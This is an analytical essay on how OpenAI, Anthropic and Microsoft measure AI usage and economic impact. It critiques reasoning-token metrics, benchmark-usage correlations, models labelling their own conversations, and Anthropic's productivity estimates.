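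Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of users grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. That figure reflects the tasks people chose to give Codex and doesn't measure how often it succeeded. Inside OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for work.

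OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that Codex produced 64% of the tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) that enterprise customers received from Codex and ChatGPT combined in June 2026. Both products run on the same models, so when a programmer moves from ChatGPT to Codex, their coding disappears from the consumer statistics without any change in what the models can do.

A better model may have changed how people use ChatGPT for images. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that media requests then rose to 7.8% of messages. The timing fits this explanation, but media requests had already been increasing that year, and the publicity and more visible button that come with a new feature could also have increased them.

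### The spread of work activities

The October release also sorts work messages into 165 of O*NET's work activities, for nearly 100 countries and seven quarters. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports that in early 2025 the ten most common activities made up 56.0% of work requests, averaged over 74 countries with complete data. By the third quarter of 2026 their share had fallen to 51.1%, as people spread their requests over more kinds of work.

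More capable models could produce that pattern, but so could new users, as probably happened with Copilot in 2024. In the United States, a category that includes programming and other software work fell from 11.7% to 6.7% of work requests in the year to early 2026, while requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0%. Some of that change may be due to programmers moving to Codex.

Practice may also play a part. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that, six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days. The second result is weaker evidence because, like Anthropic's task coverage, it is a running total that can only rise. Daily messages can also fall, but new models appeared during the period, so practice alone may not account for the increase.

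### The capability overhang

In January 2026, OpenAI shifted from studying what people ask to studying how much of the models' ability they use. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. To estimate it, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working through a problem before it answers, and called the total "thinking capabilities".

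OpenAI found that, among subscribers to the same paid plan, Plus, users at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. They used almost three times as many per message, which implies that they also sent somewhat more than twice as many messages. OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times as many tokens as the typical Plus user and more than five times as many per message.

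The sevenfold difference compares one group of users with another rather than with the limits of the model, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this makes it an "imperfect proxy". Most activities have a few very heavy participants, so a gap like this could appear whether users had left much of the model's capability unused or very little.

A model typically generates more reasoning tokens when a question is harder, so the total partly reflects difficulty. But it also depends on how many questions people ask and which settings they use. Someone who asks 10 hard questions a month, at 2,000 tokens each, uses as many tokens as someone who asks 100 easy ones at 200 each. If the second person switches to a setting that makes the model reason for 1,400 tokens every time, their total rises sevenfold, even though the questions are the same.

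Token counts are an especially poor measure of ability when models change. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on three coding tests while using fewer tokens. If every user switched to GPT-5.5 and kept asking the same questions, token counts could fall, and by OpenAI's measure people would seem to be using less of what AI can do.

Comparisons between countries have further problems. Users in leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens as those in lagging ones, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. OpenAI notes that a $20 monthly subscription costs a larger share of income in poorer countries, so subscribers there may be unusually keen. The same selection effect distorts comparisons of Claude's success rates. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* adds that OpenAI cannot see how much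 people use rival models, and objects to OpenAI treating heavier use of reasoning as a sign of higher productivity.

To support the link with productivity, OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. Those features may have saved them time, or their jobs may have suited AI from the start. The savings are also the workers' own estimates.

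OpenAI also has a commercial interest here. It sells access to its models, so it benefits when governments and employers see low consumption as a shortfall to correct, and in the same report it offers governments its programs for schools, health systems and start-ups. This interest doesn't make the sevenfold figure wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that typical users would gain from consuming more, which token counts can't provide.

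Elsewhere, the report has better evidence of unused ability. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least once a month, 14% had never used a reasoning model and 19% had never used data analysis, although their employers were paying for both. Some of these people may not have needed either. To show that they were missing something useful, OpenAI would need a benchmark that measures what the models could do with those people's work.

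### Benchmark gains and business use

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark for professional work, consists of 1,320 self-contained tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. The tasks include drafting a legal brief and preparing a spreadsheet, and experts judge the results against work by human professionals. GPT-5.2 reached the professionals' level on about 70% of the tasks. Because each task comes with its materials and a clear assignment, a high score does not show that a model can find out what a client needs or carry a project through several months.

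On December 2, 2026, OpenAI published *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a report by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar that compares gains on this benchmark with changes in use. The report examines how customers on OpenAI's Business and Enterprise plans use frontier models, meaning the company's large reasoning models. OpenAI brought out the GPT-5.5 family in April 2026, followed it with GPT-5.6 three months later, and released GPT-6 in September.

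Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that weekly requests to frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April 20 and November 22, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold. The share of requests that business users sent to frontier models therefore grew about two and a half times (3.5 ÷ 1.4).

Better models could explain that, if users noticed the improvement, but so could a lower price, a higher usage limit or a new default model. We can't tell these causes apart from the totals alone. Comparing departments is more informative, because price cuts and new defaults would probably affect most of them similarly, whereas a model may improve more at legal work than at sales.

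Mokski and Sarkar made this comparison for 19 departments. The frontier models' share of use tended to grow faster, relative to its starting level, in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation was 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Squaring a linear correlation gives the proportion of the variation that a straight line accounts for:

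r² = 0.34² ≈ 0.12

Differences in benchmark gains therefore account for about 12% of the differences in growth between departments, and other influences and noise account for the rest. OpenAI concludes that benchmarks may help to forecast use but don't capture everything that affects it.

Even the 12% is uncertain, because it comes from only 19 departments. A standard calculation, which treats them as a random sample from a larger set, gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of about −0.14 to 0.69. The data are therefore compatible with a fairly strong relationship, no relationship, or a weak one in the opposite direction. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur about 15% of the time. With the same correlation, the interval would exclude zero only if there were around 34 departments or more.

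Starting levels could also create part of the relationship. A department whose frontier share rises from 2% to 4% has doubled its share, while one that goes from 40% to 60% has increased its share by only half, despite gaining ten times as many percentage points. If the departments that used frontier models least were also those where earlier models had scored worst on GDPval, they had the most room to grow on both measures. The two gains would then be correlated even if nobody chose a model for its new abilities.

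The correlation also depends on which tasks GDPval covers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few kinds of work. They have a competing benchmark to promote, but if the tasks that drew a department to GPT-5.6 are not in GDPval, the correlation will understate how much capability influences use.

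OpenAI built the models, designed the benchmark and holds the usage records. The benchmark, *GDPval*, includes 220 public tasks, so outsiders can check some of the capability scores, but they can't recalculate the growth in each department's use without the business logs. OpenAI may also have promoted GPT-5.6 most actively to the departments where the model had improved most on GDPval. If so, the promotion would explain part of the link between benchmark gains and growth in use.

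## The objection that the companies are measuring themselves

Anthropic and Microsoft are in much the same position as OpenAI. Each company decides what to publish about its own product, uses language models to judge the conversations, and keeps those conversations private. Publishing only the results that suit the company and relying on a poor classifier are separate problems, and a company could have either one without the other.

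### What the companies choose to publish

Technology companies have long produced research showing that their products make people more productive. In *OpenAI takes stab at gauging productivity gains, AI economic impact*, Constellation Research says that all such research has "some element of marketing involved", but that OpenAI's figures are still worth studying because so many people use ChatGPT.

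Some of the companies' choices are technical, such as how broadly they categorize usage. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) shows that Anthropic first reported its results by O*NET task, Microsoft by work activity and OpenAI by a still broader category, which makes their figures hard to compare. Other choices affect how the product looks, as when OpenAI made light use look like wasted ability by calling reasoning tokens "thinking capabilities".

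A more serious accusation came from Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025. WIRED reported on his farewell message that December. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's sources also said that at least one other member of the economics team had left, and that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing findings on harms such as job losses. According to METR's staff page, *Tom Cunningham*, he co-authored OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT and now works at METR.

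OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Aaron Chatterji as its first chief economist in 2024. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that a company that releases AI must also "take agency for the outcomes". Gizmodo notes in *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* that Chatterji, the first author of the ChatGPT study, reportedly answers to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs.

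Lehane was also central to a 2026 New York Times report by Jasmine Sun, whose anonymous sources said he had stopped or sidelined several projects, including studies of the gender gap and the urban-rural divide in ChatGPT use. Lehane told Sun, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, points out that this is not a denial and argues that OpenAI has made itself the editor of evidence legislators need. He credits Anthropic with publishing more findings that embarrass it, such as an experiment in which junior engineers who used Claude Code understood their work less well. He adds that publishing bad results is also part of Anthropic's brand.

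These accounts rely heavily on anonymous sources. They concern what OpenAI left out, and none accuses it of falsifying a figure. The company also has competing interests, since it gains if AI looks useful and loses if AI looks like a threat to jobs. Its finding that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day suits both. Readers therefore can't correct for the conflict of interest by discounting every published number. They can only keep in mind that a study showing where the models regularly fail might never have been released.

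### Models that grade themselves

Claude labels Claude's conversations, and OpenAI's models label both ChatGPT's and Copilot's. A model may rate its own work too highly. Also, if Claude gives a wrong answer because it has learned something false, it will probably miss the error when it labels the transcript.

Anthropic tested its success classifier before using it in the January 2026 report. For Claude.ai, a researcher rated a small set of chats that Anthropic had permission to read because users had given feedback on them, and compared those ratings with Claude's. For API traffic, Anthropic used internal and synthetic data. It revised or dropped the classifiers that did badly, and found that a simple question about success matched the human ratings better than an elaborate one. It concedes that neither set of test data fully represents real traffic.

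The standard the classifiers had to meet was "directional accuracy", meaning that higher scores should go with more of whatever Anthropic is measuring. That is a much weaker requirement than getting the percentage right. The observed success rate depends on two kinds of error:

observed rate = true rate × a + (1 − true rate) × b

Here a is the share of real successes that the classifier marks as successes, and b is the share of failures that it marks as successes. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the measured success rate of 67% on Claude.ai corresponds to a true rate of 71%. If b is 0.5 instead, the true rate is 42.5%. Anthropic's account of the tests doesn't give these error rates.

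Comparing success rates between kinds of task is safer than taking each rate at face value. If Claude wrongly fails successes and wrongly passes failures at the same rates on two kinds of task, the kind with the higher true success rate will also have the higher observed rate. But these error rates may differ. A flaw in a long financial model is harder to spot than a flaw in a short email, so Claude may wrongly pass a larger share of failures on long tasks. Its success rate would then seem to fall more slowly with task length than it really does, and the 19-hour task horizon for Claude.ai would be too long.

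Claude can also be too harsh. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that when researchers ask Claude to describe problems in a conversation, it tends to find one, however minor. For example, it may call a correct answer "overconfidence" because the answer lacked a caveat. The warning is about written descriptions of groups of chats, not the success score, but it shows that the wording of a question can bias Claude's judgment in either direction. An earlier check found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their descriptions, but Anthropic says not to apply that figure to judgments of Claude's behavior, because the check covered only topics.

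Anthropic ran a better test of Claude's estimates of human working time in November 2025. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their actual hours. Claude's estimates ranked the tasks almost as well as the developers' own forecasts did, with a rank correlation of 0.44 against 0.50, which Anthropic calls "only slightly worse". The gap was wider on Anthropic's other measure, the correlation between the logarithms of estimated and actual time, at 0.46 against 0.67. Squared, these correlations mean that Claude's estimates accounted for about 21% of the variation and the developers' for about 45%. The developers had the advantage of knowing the code and how long similar jobs had taken.

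Claude also overestimated how long short tasks take and underestimated long ones. This affects any task horizon based on its estimates, because a job it estimates at five hours may take a person longer. The test covered only software tasks, so it doesn't show how well Claude estimates the time needed for a lesson plan or a legal brief.

Outside researchers have tested Claude's occupational labels, though on different material. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) covers 177,000 tools that AI agents can call, such as a connection to a calendar or a database. Fourteen people assigned tools to broad groups of O*NET tasks without seeing Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, which is a stricter test than asking them whether its answers were acceptable. They agreed with Claude on 74% of the tools, and the agreement corrected for chance was 0.57. For finer categories, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed less than 70%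 of the time.

That last figure is a reason for caution when a company changes its classifier, as Anthropic did when it switched from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 before its January 2026 report. Running both models on the same earlier sample would show how much of a reported trend comes from the switch, though not which model was right.

People would be the best judges of that, but privacy limits who can judge. At Microsoft, Tomlinson and colleagues labeled the conversations themselves by hand because the data were too sensitive for outsiders. They tuned the classifier on 95 conversations and left a separate set of 100 test conversations untouched until all the full-scale runs had finished. This guards against fitting the classifier to its own test, but the people who built the measure still decided what counts as a correct label.

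### The productivity estimate

Anthropic's estimate of AI's effect on US productivity shows how much depends on choices that outsiders can only partly check. For the first version, in November 2025, Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 chats and estimate how long each task would take a professional alone and how long it had taken with Claude. The typical saving was about 80%. Anthropic then added up the savings across the economy:

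extra growth per year = 1/10 × Σ w × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)

The weight w is the task's share of all US wages, and the division by ten spreads the gain over a decade. Suppose a task accounts for 1% of wages and Claude cuts the time it takes from five hours to one. Then it contributes 0.01 × ln 5, or about 1.6% over the decade, which is 0.16 percentage points a year. Tasks that don't appear in the chats contribute nothing.

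The total came to 1.8 percentage points a year, enough to double the rate of growth since 2019. The calculation assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that the models never improve. TIME told its readers to take the numbers "with a large pinch of salt" because the method was unorthodox. Anthropic itself pointed out that Claude has no data on the time people spend checking and correcting its work after a chat. Controlled trials had found smaller savings, of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%. One had found that AI slowed people down, although some of these trials used older models.

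In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million chats and a million API records, and tried several other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Chats | API |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt succeeds | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Savings discounted for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Discounted, and slow tasks act as bottlenecks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| No discount, and workers shift toward the tasks AI speeds up | 2.2 | 2.6 |
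| No discount, and rare tasks count too | About 5 | – |

Anthropic discounted for unreliable work by multiplying each task's saving by Claude's success rate, which is itself based on Claude's verdicts. The bottleneck version accounts for slower tasks limiting the gain from faster ones, as when a teacher plans lessons faster but still has to spend the same hours in the classroom. How much this matters depends on how easily one task can replace another within a job. Anthropic assumed a value for this rather than measuring it, and a different value produces the higher figures in the fourth row.

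The last row appears only in a footnote. A sample ten times as large contains many more rare tasks, and Anthropic had to decide whether to count them. It counted only tasks that made up at least 0.02% of the chats, or 200 in a million, and says it chose this cutoff because it reproduced the earlier 1.8. If it had counted every task with at least 15 chats, the estimate would have been about 5. The cutoff matters this much because the formula gives every American worker who does a task the full saving once the task passes it, no matter how many people asked Claude about the task.

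Anthropic can reasonably reply that the first sample already had a similar minimum, 15 chats in 100,000, or 0.015%. But that minimum was set to protect users' privacy, not because economists had reason to think rarer tasks didn't matter, so the second 1.8 doesn't independently confirm the first. If Anthropic had only wanted to impress investors, it could have put 5 in its headline. Instead, it published several lower figures and disclosed how it had chosen the cutoff. Even so, its choices moved the answer between 0.6 and 5.

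Anthropic releases much of its data by task, so outsiders can try other cutoffs, but they can't check the time savings that go into the total. In one example, users developed a curriculum in 11 minutes, and Claude estimated that it would otherwise have taken 4.5 hours. Someone would have to read the chats and ask the teachers how much they rewrote to find out whether the curriculum was any good.

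### Other sources of evidence

Published datasets let other people study their own questions. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, for example, used Anthropic's split between automation and augmentation to study shifts in the labor market. OpenAI also offers its usage statistics for download. This reduces the companies' control over how the data is interpreted, but economists who use it still rely on the companies' labels and can't check them against the underlying conversations.

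In August 2026 Anthropic went further and published the results of a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic could object only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidential information or accuracy, and the researchers were free to publish unwelcome findings. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential work, which earlier research had suggested they mostly kept for themselves. Anthropic chose dates for METR's study that spanned a model release, so that METR could compare usage before and after. METR's early results suggest that newer models save users more time.

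The pilot answers the complaint about who chooses the questions well, though Anthropic picked groups it already knew. It does less to address the complaint about self-grading, because Claude still answered every question about every chat. However, METR checked Claude's time estimates against an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated.

The outside researchers did not see any conversations either. Anthropic paid for and ran the data collection, left out business and API customers, and reviewed the results before passing them on. It removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of chats in each study, mostly groups that described ways around its safeguards. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic dropped one of the Oxford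 group's questions because it suspected that the wording had caused Claude to answer incorrectly.

OpenAI keeps more control over publication. Its Economic Research Exchange, launched in June 2026, offers outside economists usage data under a confidentiality agreement, but never the conversations themselves. In its request for proposals, OpenAI promises them independence in design and analysis but requires them to coordinate publication with the company to ensure, among other things, "appropriate context", a vaguer condition than any of Anthropic's.

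Researchers who use public chats don't need a company's permission, and anyone can read the chats and dispute a label. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) matches public chats to detailed work activities. For each of 200 activities, its method finds the 300 most similar conversations, then has language models judge all 60,000 pairs. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) describes a system that uses models anyone can download to label chats, so other researchers can repeat the labeling or try a different model. These projects address both self-grading and secrecy, but their sample is a weakness. WildChat leans toward casual and creative use, so it provides little evidence of how well AI handles a company's accounts.

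Services such as OpenRouter pass requests to many companies' models, so their records can show customers moving from one company's model to another's. A routing service also has less reason to favor either company. But customers may switch because of price, and these records are private too.

Surveys of workers and firms don't depend on usage logs. They can cover people who use several chatbots or none, and can include questions about whether an employer used what the AI produced. The answers are still opinions, and people may misremember how much time they saved. Researchers can learn more by showing workers a specific piece of AI output and asking whether it is good enough. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used this method to collect ratings of AI work on 12,078 examples of 6,648 O*NET tasks, most of which would take a person between one and ten hours.

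This design deals with all three complaints, because outsiders set the tasks, people judge the results, and nobody needs a company's private chats. It also avoids the selection effect in usage data. However, the researchers used GPT-4 to screen the tasks, and kept only those on which it predicted that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. Because an older model had already classified these tasks as suitable for AI, the ratings don't show how well AI does work in general.
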